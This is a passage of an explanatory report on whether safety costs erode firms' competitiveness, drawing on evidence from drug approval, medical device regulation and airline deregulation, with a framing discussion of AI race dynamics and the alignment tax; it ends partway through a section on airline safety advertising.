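# Do safety costs erode competitiveness? Evidence from drugs, aviation, finance and chemicals, and what it implies for AI

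## What does it mean for safety costs to be competed away?

Safety oversight means the testing, review, monitoring, and capital or design rules that firms and governments use to prevent harm. Drug makers must run trials on patients before they can sell a medicine. Aircraft makers have to certify new designs, banks hold capital against losses, and chemical plants pay for equipment to contain leaks. These measures cost money and time, and the firms that pay for them also compete hard for customers. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position, but most of their safety measures are still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts.

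Competition can in principle erode such measures. If one firm pays for safety and a rival does not, the rival can charge less or release its product sooner, and customers move to it. The careful firm then has to cut its own safety spending or shrink. If every firm reasons this way, the whole market ends up with less safety than any of them wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem in AI, where a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

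People in the industry say much the same. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported insiders' view that the AI race and the push for safety may be irreconcilable. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all called for slower AI development. Any of these companies could in theory slow down alone, but their proposals depend on the others joining in, and partly on government. Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official interviewed for the same article, suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by punctuality and the absence of crashes. Airlines compete fiercely and their planes seldom crash, which is some reason to doubt that competition always overrides safety.

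### The race to the bottom

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, set out the argument, drawing on a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose several companies are building a similar system, and each would rather finish first than second, and second than third. If one company moves money and staff from safety to faster development, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly what they were before, but their systems are riskier. In the extreme case, they keep cutting safety until winning is barely worth it.

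This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety level because the others have lowered theirs or may do so. A company does not need to see its competitors' cuts, since it can act on what it expects them to do.

A price war has the same structure, and buyers gain from it, so firms' shared wish to stop competing on something is not a reason to let them. Safety differs because part of the harm falls on people outside the sale, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes. Buyers also often cannot judge how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues give the example of aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect for safety.

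The argument's main weakness, which Askell and colleagues concede, is that it depends on an advantage to being first. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the rules are clear, and some management research finds that these benefits often outweigh those of leading. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast. The argument also depends on customers being unwilling to pay for safety. Where buyers can recognise a safer product and prefer it, the company earns back some of what it spent on safety.

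Drug makers gain a great deal by getting a medicine to market early, yet on the whole they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market pressure have made established industries bear the cost of their own failures, which raises the "bottom" to a level of safety most people accept. They do not test this conjecture, and they allow that some unidentified factor may be at work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the same account but takes it from Askell and colleagues, so it adds no independent support. Whether the conjecture is right depends on what happened to firms in drugs, aviation, banking and chemicals.

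### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the extra cost of an aligned AI system over an unaligned one the alignment tax. This cost can be money, computing power, lost performance or delay. An aligned system is, roughly, one that robustly tries to do what the people responsible for it want. In a 2019 talk, quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase for the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment", and he credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no AI.

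Christiano distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it. The EA Forum entry on the term explains that paying it means persuading developers to bear the cost or helping groups of them bear it together. Reducing it means doing technical work to develop algorithms that are easier to align, or to align existing kinds more cheaply. Each makes the other easier. In a 2019 comment in the thread *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, Christiano compared AI with cars. If safety is cheap and the moral case is clear, the few leading manufacturers might all invest in it, or legislators might require it. But however much people care about safety, they won't drive safe cars if nobody knows how to build them.

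In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano guesses that society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems but is unlikely to handle a tenfold one. Christiano roughly estimates that with a tenfold gap, compounding could multiply the share of influence held by people who invested in unsafe systems between 30 and 1,000 times in a decade, so a handful of defectors would be enough to undermine any agreement. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team, is more pessimistic in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, writing that even a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can switch between AI models so easily.

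Both figures are guesses, and they conflict less than they seem to because they assume different situations. Leike has in mind a company that bears safety costs its competitors do not, while Christiano is thinking of a society in which researchers and regulators make every unsafe project at least slightly harder.

Leike also divides the tax into three forms. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version, a development tax is the expense of doing the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. A performance tax can be expressed as the extra computing power the aligned system needs to do as well as the unaligned one. A system that has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. If it has to produce four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 1.3 times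 as much, a tax of 30%. (The essay gives 40%, but a reader corrected the figure in a comment on the LessWrong copy.) Developers have measured taxes of various sizes, some below zero.

### One firm's cost and everyone's cost

A safety cost is unilateral if only one firm in a market bears it, and common if all competitors do. The Cournot duopoly, the standard textbook case of two competing firms, helps illustrate how much this difference matters.

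Two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to make, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the first firm c1 and the second firm c2. The first firm's profit is its margin times its output, (100 − q1 − q2 − c1) × q1, and this is largest when q1 = (100 − c1 − q2)/2. The same holds for the second firm with the labels swapped. Solving the two equations together gives:

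q1 = (100 − 2c1 + c2)/3

At that point each firm's margin equals its output, so its profit is its output squared. With both unit costs at 40, each firm sells 20 at a price of 60 and earns 400. A safety measure that adds 5% to unit cost would raise it from 40 to 42.

| | Neither firm pays | Only firm 1 pays | Both firms pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 20 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| Firm 2's output | 20 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
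| Price | 60 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| Firm 1's market share | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Firm 1's profit | 400 | 348 | 374 |
| Firm 2's profit | 400 | 427 | 374 |

If firm 1 alone pays for the safety measure, its profit falls 13% and its rival's rises 7%. If both firms pay, each keeps a 50% market share and its profit falls about 7%. Firm 1 loses about half as much when both pay because the price rises further, so buyers cover two-thirds of the extra unit cost instead of one-third.

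The table also shows a race to the bottom, because a firm earns 52 or 53 more by skipping the measure, whatever its rival does. On profit alone, the race doesn't hurt the firms, since they earn 400 each when both skip and 374 when both pay. It leaves them worse off only if safety is worth something to them. Suppose an accident at either firm would hurt both by frightening customers, so that each firm's safety measure is worth some amount b to each of them. Both firms gain from paying together once b is above 13, but neither will pay alone until b is above about 52. Between those values, both would welcome a rule requiring the measure, though neither would take it alone. A penalty of more than about 53 for skipping would also get both firms to pay for the measure, even if b were zero. This is what Askell and colleagues mean by making firms bear the cost of their failures.

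The size of the tax also matters. If firm 1 alone pays a tax of 10% instead of 5%, it keeps 45% of the market and loses a quarter of its profit. At 75% it sells nothing, and Christiano's tenfold gap is far larger than that.

These figures come from one simple model, and a safety cost can do more or less damage in real markets. If the two firms competed on price and customers could switch freely, firm 2 could charge slightly less than 42 and take every sale. Leike worries that switching between AI models is easy, which would make this kind of loss more likely. Firm 1 would lose less if its customers were loyal or valued safety. The effect also depends on whether the cost is one-off or per unit. A one-off bill of 52 would cut firm 1's profit by the same 13% but leave its output and market share unchanged, because it does not change the cost of the next unit. Some AI safety costs look like this.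 Leike judged that most of the development work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, would have taken about the same effort for a model ten times larger or smaller.

### Four losses that are easy to confuse

The complaint that safety rules hurt competitiveness can refer to different kinds of loss. In the narrowest sense, a careful firm loses sales to its rivals. This happens only when the firm bears a safety cost that its rivals don't, so a rule that also binds the rivals removes the disadvantage.

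Regulated firms as a group can also lose business to less regulated firms or places, which is called leakage. For example, a capital rule may bind every bank equally, making it a common cost among banks, while borrowers go to a lender that is not legally a bank. A cost is therefore common only among the firms that the rule covers.

The boundary may be a national border, in which case a country loses production or investment to other countries. Bengio and colleagues note that governments face the same trade-off as firms if they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures, and that firms may relocate to escape stricter rules. Askell and colleagues think AI companies can generally move easily, so a national rule might lead countries to compete by regulating less. They also point to research in which regulatory competition, together with international cooperation, raised standards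 instead.

Finally, safety costs can shrink an industry or slow its innovation even if no one else takes its business. When both firms in the example pay for safety, total output falls from 40 to 38.7, about 3%. Leike argues that even an AI developer with no competitors would face such losses, because a weaker model is worth less to customers, high development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay loses sales. Rules about rivals can't prevent these losses, so they have to be weighed against the benefits of the added safety.

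Evidence about one of these losses is often treated as evidence about another. A large compliance cost, meaning what firms spend to meet safety rules, does not show that careful firms lose to careless ones if every firm pays it. Stable market shares also do not show that an industry is still inventing as quickly as before. The argument about an AI race concerns business moving to less careful firms.

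### Why the losses are hard to measure

Many figures for the cost of a safety rule are forecasts made before the rule took effect, and the firms that supply the numbers may have reason to inflate them. Safety work can also get faster with practice. Leike reports that aligning GPT-3, the model behind InstructGPT, took about nine months, and that the team could later produce a fairly good model within three because it could reuse data and code. Leike adds that more capable models will need new methods, so the saving may not last. Forecasts can also be too low. One that counts only compliance cost will miss the delay cost, which is what a firm loses when a safety step makes its product arrive later, and the products that the firm gave up on.

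Comparing safe firms with unsafe ones can mislead for a different reason. A profitable firm can afford more safety, so safe firms may do well in the data even if safety loses them business. The bias can also run the other way, if firms in trouble after an accident spend the most on safety. Firms differ in many other respects too. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and the two competitors won more users. Leike, who uses this example, calls the link between tighter limits and fewer users "only correlation", because the products differed in several other ways.

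A common cost does not change market shares. In the two-firm example, both firms lose 7% of their profit and buyers pay 2% more, but each firm's share stays at 50%.

Researchers usually address some of these problems with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in a similar unaffected group. If sales grow from 100 to 104 in a country with a new safety rule, and from 100 to 112 in a similar country without one, a before-and-after comparison in the first country shows growth of 4 and no harm. The difference-in-differences estimate is 4 minus 12, a loss of 8. Because each group is compared with its own past, lasting differences between the groups, such as one being richer, don't affect the estimate. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can observe directly.

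Comparing regulated firms with unaffected ones also overstates the loss when the two groups compete. When only firm 1 in the example pays the safety cost, its output falls by 1.33 and firm 2's rises by 0.67. Using firm 2 as the comparison gives an estimated loss of 2, which is 50% more than the true loss because it includes firm 2's gain. A good comparison group therefore has to resemble the regulated firms closely without competing with them for customers, and such groups are hard to find.

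## What has safety regulation cost drug and medical device makers?

A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective. This requirement, called premarket approval, applies to foreign and domestic firms alike, so they all face roughly the same cost. Medical devices face similar rules, which are stricter for riskier products. The rules have changed several times for some countries or products but not others, which gives researchers comparison groups that are hard to find elsewhere.

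### The steps to approval

The company begins with laboratory and animal tests. It sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people. Phase 1 trials give the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials look for signs that it works in patients, and phase 3 trials measure its benefits and side effects in much larger groups. The company then submits all its evidence, and the FDA approves the drug or turns it down. Many companies run further trials after approval (phase 4).

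*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates what each stage of development costs for an average drug, using FDA records and the prices in thousands of trial contracts from 2000 to 2018.

| Stage | Patients per trial | Months until next stage | Chance of moving on | Direct cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | – | 31 | 68% | 11.8 |
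| Phase 1 | 51 | 17 | 60% | 7.1 |
| Phase 2 | 235 | 27 | 36% | 21.0 |
| Phase 3 | 630 | 26 | 66% | 89.3 |
| FDA review | – | 16 | 88% | 2.6 |
| Phase 4, after approval | 708 | – | – | 40.9 |

Getting a drug approved takes almost ten years. Only 8.5% of the drugs that enter laboratory testing reach the market, a figure calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each stage.

### What a new drug costs

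The last column adds up to $172.7 million, in 2018 dollars, for a drug that reaches the market. Most candidates don't, and the company also has to recover what it spent on them. Sertkaya and colleagues account for this by dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it reaches the market. Laboratory and animal tests cost only $11.8 million per candidate, but about twelve candidates start for every one that succeeds, so the tests cost $139 million per approved drug. With failures included, the total for all stages is $515.8 million per approved drug.

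The rest of the cost is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while waiting for approval. Sertkaya and colleagues assume a return of 11% a year, so a dollar spent ten years before approval has to bring back about $3. Including this cost of capital raises the total to $879.3 million, five times the original figure.

Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, started from company accounts instead. They used the research spending of 268 drug developers to estimate a cost per patient-month (one person taking part in a trial for one month), then applied it to 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median drug cost $150 million directly, $193 million with the cost of capital, and $708 million with the cost of failed drugs as well. The mean with both additions was $1.31 billion, because a few drugs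 were extremely expensive. Leaving out two of the 38 lowers it to $950 million.

Mulcahy and colleagues' mean cost per drug is about 50% higher than Sertkaya and colleagues', probably in part because company accounts include early research, overheads and trials that mainly serve marketing. Both teams find that failures affect the cost of a drug more than anything else, multiplying it by three or more.

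### How much of this is safety oversight?

Neither study separates what companies spend because of the rules from what they would spend anyway. The narrowest estimate of regulatory spending includes only the FDA review, at $2.6 million, or 1.5% of the direct cost. A much broader estimate includes all trials before approval, at $117.4 million, or 68%.

The broad estimate of regulation's cost is surely too high, because a company with no regulator would still want to know whether its drug worked, if only to persuade doctors to prescribe it. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 article by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, cites Dr Pettinga of the drug maker Eli Lilly, who argued that firms would have adopted many of the newer and costlier safety tests without any legal requirement, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. The cost of failed drugs is even harder to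 attribute to regulation. A trial showing that a drug does not work may save the company an expensive launch, but if the drug would have sold well anyway, the rule deprived the company of a product.

Sertkaya and colleagues report that the industry's spending on research and development rose from 11.9% of sales in 2008 to 17.7% in 2019. Companies do only some of this research to satisfy regulators, so that part takes less than a fifth of their revenue. This limit doesn't include the costs of delays and abandoned drugs. To measure those, researchers have to study what happens when the rules change.

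### The 1962 amendments

From 1938, US law required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and a drug won approval automatically if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress amended the law to require companies also to prove that a drug worked. The amendments ended automatic approval and gave the FDA power over human trials and advertising claims. According to rough figures in Grabowski and colleagues, the average review took seven months before the change and 27 months from 1967.

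The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the damage in 1973, which Mulligan (2021) summarises in *Peltzman Revisited*. Peltzman used demand trends from before 1962 to predict that 41 new drugs a year would have appeared without the amendments. The actual number was 16.

The law aimed to keep out ineffective drugs, but it seemed to reduce the number of effective new ones too. Using ratings from hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, Peltzman found that fewer than 10% of new drugs appeared to be ineffective, both before and after 1962. He concluded that the amendments, after subtracting their benefits, hurt consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

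This method attributes to the law all of the decline that demand does not explain, but Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes. Thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law. The boom of the 1950s may have exhausted the easy discoveries. Safety testing was also becoming more sophisticated and expensive. FDA officials argued that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, but Grabowski and colleagues find little support for this. New drugs launched in 1957–61 made up 20% of US drug sales at the end of that period, while those launched in 1967–71 made up only 5.5%.

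To separate the effect of the amendments from other causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain. British companies worked with the same science, and thalidomide had hit Britain directly, but the country did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. Something clearly affected both countries, but the United States did worse by a further factor of two. Using several versions of the comparison, Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 over the following decade, which means they accounted for about 44% to 57% of what a new drug then cost.

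This estimate may be too low because Grabowski and colleagues treat the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963 and British firms had to meet the American rules to sell in America. On the other hand, their British figures cover only two years before the US law changed, too few to show whether the countries had been on similar paths. Later figures give some support to the view that regulation reduced research productivity. After Britain tightened its own law in 1971, its research productivity fell faster than America's, by 58% against 26% between 1966–70 and 1970–74. Peltzman was probably right that the amendments kept many drugs off the market, but wrong to attribute the entire fall to them.

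Mulligan agrees with Peltzman, citing two more recent episodes. One concerns generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Doctors already know these medicines work, so a slow review protects patients less, yet the median approval in 2015 took 42 months. In 2017 the FDA began prioritizing generics in markets with few sellers. Approvals rose from 54 a month to 73, and inflation-adjusted prescription prices fell 1.5% over two years, after rising 3.7% over the previous two. Using a model, Mulligan estimates that the net benefit of the extra competition since 2012 is roughly 1% of what the original drugs earned under patent.

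The other episode is the approval of COVID-19 vaccines. Mulligan estimates that a six-month delay would have cost the United States around $1 trillion in deaths and lost activity, with a range from about $0.5 trillion to $2 trillion depending on the method and assumptions. This shows how expensive waiting can be, but a pandemic vaccine is close to the most extreme case. Most of the loss would also have fallen on the public rather than on vaccine makers. Neither episode helps establish how much of the fall after 1962 was due to the law.

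### Moving medical devices to lighter rules

Medical devices offer a cleaner test, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types but not for similar ones. It sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices are the riskiest and generally need evidence from clinical trials, at an average cost of about $75 million. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million and delays the product by ten months. For most Class I devices, such as hospital beds, the maker only registers its facility. The cost figures come from a survey of 204 companies, most of them at an early stage, so they may not describe large manufacturers well.

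Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used difference-in-differences to study what happened when the FDA moved device types to a lower regulatory class. For example, daily-wear soft contact lenses moved from Class III to Class II, while extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III. Rogers compared the types that moved with three groups: types with similar numbers before the change (the preferred comparison), types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved later.

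The method would fail if the FDA had picked device types in which invention was about to surge anyway. Rogers argues that the timing mostly reflected bureaucracy. For example, the decision on contact lenses took about ten years, largely because the key data were confidential. Rogers also excluded moves from Class III to Class II that companies had petitioned for, since firms may ask for lighter rules just when they have something to sell. In the decade before the remaining moves, invention followed similar trends in the two groups.

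Only twelve device types in the study moved from Class III to Class II, but the effects were large. In the preferred comparison, patent filings rose by 140% and submissions of new devices to the FDA by 315%. The number of firms entering with their first device rose by 600%, but from a very low base, with a typical device type going from one such firm every 14 years to one every two. The new patents also drew more citations than the old ones, so firms were not just filing trivial variations. Submissions jumped immediately because firms already had finished products, some of them on sale in Europe, while patents rose over several years as new research got going.

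The moves from Class II to Class I had weaker effects on invention. Patent filings rose by 62%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the preferred comparison, and the number of firms patenting in a device type for the first time rose by 72%. The price of outpatient procedures that use the devices fell by about 27% (Rogers reports 32%, in logarithmic units). This estimate covers only 15 device types, and it measures the price of the whole procedure because no good data exist on the prices of the devices themselves. When Rogers used human coders instead of a language model to match devices to procedures, the estimated fall was only about 13%. Procedures using devices that moved from Class III to Class II did not get noticeably cheaper, but Rogers could match only three of those device types.

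### Did patients come to more harm?

After the devices moved from Class II to Class I, reports of serious harm fell relative to the comparison groups. Rogers estimates the drop at 61–71% for hospitalisations and, less certainly, 40–70% for deaths.

The results are less reassuring for device types moved from Class III to Class II. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type in the preferred comparison, from one every four years. The other two comparisons show increases of similar size, but these could be due to chance. Rogers summarises the results as showing no systematic change in safety. More devices in use would produce more reports even if each device were as safe as before, but Rogers did not have enough data on use to check whether this explains the rise, so an increase in harm remains possible.

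Rogers offers two explanations for why a product would become safer when the regulator stops reviewing it. One is liability. In the 1990s a company could often defend itself against injured patients by pointing out that the FDA had cleared its Class II device. Class I devices have no such clearance, so a company whose device was moved to Class I lost this defence and had more to fear from a lawsuit. The threat should affect large companies most, because a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes can escape part of the bill through bankruptcy. Consistent with this, Rogers found that large firms became much more likely to file patents that mention safety, and that serious events fell less at small firms.

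In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. By then most of these devices had no special protection in court, so the move changed the rules without changing liability. Rogers found no improvement or deterioration in safety, which is consistent with the liability explanation. However, the timing of the first big move to Class I, in 1996, complicates that explanation. The Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices that same year, so many devices that stayed in Class II were losing their protection at about the same time.

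The second explanation is the age of the device type. When a type has been in use for decades, manufacturers and regulators know how it tends to fail, so a review before sale is less likely to uncover new problems. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II stops being harmful once the type is about 30 years old, and that the threshold for moves from Class II to Class I is 63 years. More than 80% of Class III types have passed the 30-year mark, which would make them candidates for lighter rules. But the thresholds are rough. When Rogers measures safety by the number of serious events instead of their share of all reports, age has no statistically clear effect on how moves from Class II to Class I change safety.

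Both explanations could be true, since liability could determine which firms improve while a device's age determines whether that device improves. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would monitor them.

Fiedler's slides on an earlier draft, *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, identify a flaw in the safety data. The FDA's database of harmful events did not include manufacturers' reports until 1996, just when many devices were moving to Class I. It recorded so few events before then that similar trends in the two groups prove little. This may explain Rogers's odd estimate that hospitalisations fell by 1.77 a year per device type, from a starting level of only 0.14. The estimate makes sense only if hospitalisations rose, but by less than they did for the comparison devices.

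Rogers accepts that the wider coverage probably inflated the early declines, but points out that serious reports from other sources, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell. Rogers also notes that, starting about seven years after the moves, the FDA recorded roughly half as many recalls for the deregulated devices as for the comparison group. These findings make a real improvement more likely, but its size is still unknown.

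Fiedler also doubts that the results for Class III would hold for other devices in that class, because the types the FDA chose to move were unlike the rest. Rogers agrees that the estimates apply only to the less risky devices in each class, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the FDA stopped asking for trials of, say, a new heart valve. Fiedler also questioned how the draft turned patent values into a benefit to society, which Rogers now puts at about $53 million a year per device type. But Fiedler accepts that a device's class can have a big effect on patents and entry.

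### Who bears the cost

All sellers face the same approval rule, so a careless company cannot win customers by skipping the trials. But real firms differ, unlike those in the two-firm example, and much of the cost of approval is the same no matter how much a product sells. Spending $75 million on approval hardly matters for a device that will earn a billion dollars, but it rules out one that would earn $50 million.

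Experience with regulators matters too. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, submissions from the firms with the least experience of its procedures rose by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Rogers checked whether 20 new makers of spinal implants were subsidiaries of established companies and found that only one was. Small drug developers are at a similar disadvantage. Mulcahy and colleagues find that firms outside the top 20 pay 38% more per patient-month in clinical trials than the top 20, and that the smallest fifth of firms pay 81% more than the largest fifth. Large firms may run their trials more efficiently or run different kinds of trial.

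Slow approval can therefore benefit companies already in the market. Teva owned more generic approvals than any other firm, and its share price crashed in the summer of 2017. Mulligan quotes its chief executive, who blamed "greater competition" from the rise in generic approvals. With fewer competitors, buyers pay higher prices, and patients go without the drugs that nobody developed.

Grabowski and colleagues note that after 1962 American companies launched a growing share of their discoveries in Britain before, or instead of, launching them at home. But a British company that wanted American customers still had to satisfy the FDA, which usually insisted on trials in the United States. Harmonised testing rules later reduced this duplication. The requirements depended on where a firm sold its drugs, so moving abroad gave no firm a cheaper way into the American market.

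## What does safety cost in aviation, and do markets punish crashes?

Aircraft makers, like drug makers, need a regulator's approval before they can sell a new product, but in aviation the manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking. Aviation also offers a good test of whether customers punish unsafe firms, because crashes are widely reported and investors can react the next morning.

### How an airliner gets approved

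In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new airliner design by issuing a type certificate. The process typically takes several years, according to *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison of American and European practice by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The manufacturer first describes the planned aircraft and proposes which safety standards should apply. It then agrees with the FAA on the exact requirements and how it will prove the design meets each one, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. Finally, it runs the tests on a prototype and submits the results. It generally has five years to finish, though it can ask for more time.

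The FAA delegates many decisions about whether a design complies to the manufacturer's own employees. They must work independently and free from undue pressure, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Before approving the design, the FAA checks that the paperwork is complete and looks at the high-risk areas. It does not usually re-examine the technical reasoning behind the manufacturer's decisions. The European regulator also relies on manufacturers, but its engineers evaluate that reasoning, concentrating on the riskier parts. GAO could not tell whether either approach produces safer aircraft.

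A manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft can apply for an amended certificate. The FAA then reviews the changes and their effect on the original design. This gives manufacturers a reason to modify an old design instead of starting a new one.

We lack good estimates of how much of the cost of developing an airliner comes from certification. As with drug trials, this cost is hard to isolate because a company with no regulator would still test its wings and engines. The years spent on certification are also not all delay, because the manufacturer is still designing the aircraft during the early stages. Boeing and Airbus, the two largest makers of airliners, both need approval in America and Europe, where regulators keep their standards similar, so the two companies face mostly the same certification costs.

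### Did price competition make flying more dangerous?

Until 1978, a federal board suppressed price competition between US airlines. The government then let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, while the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. Critics predicted that airlines would skimp on safety to survive.

The accident record does not support them. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) found that large carriers had 36% fewer accidents per departure in 1979–87 than in 1970–78. Accidents had already been falling for decades, so the better question is whether the improvement slowed. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) fitted a trend to the years 1955–86, in which accidents per departure fell by about 6% a year, and found no sign that the rate rose above the trend after deregulation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research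 with four more years of data, found the rate for 1987–90 slightly above the trend, but four years are too few to distinguish a real change from chance.

The causes of accidents also suggest that airlines did not skimp on maintenance, since skimping should have led to more accidents that began with equipment failure. In one study that Rose reviews, such accidents fell by 71% for the established airlines, compared with 54% for accidents of all kinds.

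Airlines' safety efforts looked worse. Moses and Savage cite reports of less experienced pilots and a union survey in which pilots described more postponed repairs and pressure to fly with faulty systems. Newer jets needed less maintenance, and some of the earlier spending may have been wasteful, so accidents could have fallen even if airlines spent less on safety. But the accident figures cover only the most serious failures, and a loss of safety margin could take years to show up in them.

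The safety of new airlines is harder to judge. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger on an established US jet airline had a 1 in 11.8 million chance of dying on a given flight, compared with 1 in 870,000 on a new one. That difference was due to three fatal accidents, at three of the 19 new airlines. The new airlines did no worse when researchers counted all accidents instead of deaths. *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage's review of the economics of airline safety, reports that a second wave of new airlines in the early 1990s did have a poorer safety record than established carriers.

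Small commuter airlines had several times the death rate of the big jet carriers. In the late 1970s, just as competition was increasing, the FAA tightened its rules for the commuter airlines on pilot qualifications, training and maintenance. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85.

### Do poorer airlines have more accidents?

An airline under financial pressure saves money immediately by cutting maintenance, but any resulting crash may be years away. If the airline goes bankrupt first, its shareholders escape much of the cost.

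Rose tested this idea on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. A rise of five percentage points in an airline's operating margin, say from 5% to 10% of revenue, was followed by about 5% fewer accidents the next year and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest at small and mid-sized airlines and may not exist at the largest. Rose suggests this is because large airlines can borrow more easily in bad years, and because the public and the FAA watch them more closely.

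The evidence is not strong. Savage notes that Rose's main result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong up to one time in ten. A later study of 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002 found much the same pattern. But in a study of 120 Canadian airlines, the small carriers with higher margins had more accidents, although those that spent more on maintenance had fewer. Accidents can cause financial trouble as well as result from it. If the effect is real, it resembles a moderate race to the bottom confined to weaker firms.

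### What a crash costs the airline

Insurance covers most of the direct cost of a crash, such as the lost aircraft and payments to victims' families. It does not cover the revenue an airline loses when customers stop flying with it, so in principle that loss could replace the financial incentive for safety that insurance removes.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared the number of passengers each airline carried after a crash with an estimate of how many it would have carried otherwise. They found little or no loss from crashes before deregulation. In 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost the equivalent of 10–15% of one month's traffic per crash, mostly within two months, but this result was barely distinguishable from chance.

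Borenstein and Zimmerman also measured how airlines' share prices moved after 62 crashes with passengers on board. Prices fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. They call this quite small relative to the total social cost. For a crash that killed 100 people, a loss of that size would be $120,000 per death.

The lost traffic implies lost revenue of more than $100 million per crash, but shareholders lost much less, and Rose doubts that savings from carrying fewer passengers could explain the gap. The traffic estimate is very imprecise, so the true loss of revenue may be far smaller. Another study in Rose's review found a larger fall in share prices, 2.3% over two days, when the pilots were at fault. Higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of that fall.

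After a crash, some passengers switch to rival airlines and others stop flying for a while. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated these effects by looking at the share prices of other airlines. Switching should help airlines that shared many routes with the crashed one, while fear of flying should hurt every airline. They found evidence of both. Because the effects work in opposite directions, rivals may gain little on average, which fits the tiny change that Borenstein and Zimmerman found in rivals' traffic. In Taiwan, fear seems to have outweighed switching. Savage cites a study there in which the crashed airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months, and its rivals temporarily lost 5%.

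One airline's crash can also hurt its rivals, as in the two-firm example, so airlines have a selfish reason to want strict rules for everyone.

A weak reaction to crashes does not prove that passengers ignore safety. As Rose points out, even a very careful airline will occasionally have a crash, so passengers may learn little from one accident about the next flight. They might still abandon an airline if they had good reason to think it careless. Studies of ordinary crashes cannot test this, because few of the airlines involved were clearly careless.

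### Why airlines do not advertise their safety

Savage notes that the main airlines within a region have statistically indistinguishable safety records and hardly mention safety in their advertising. Economic theory suggests that airlines would instead offer different levels of safety. If one charged more for extra care and another sold cheaper, riskier flights, both would face less price competition.

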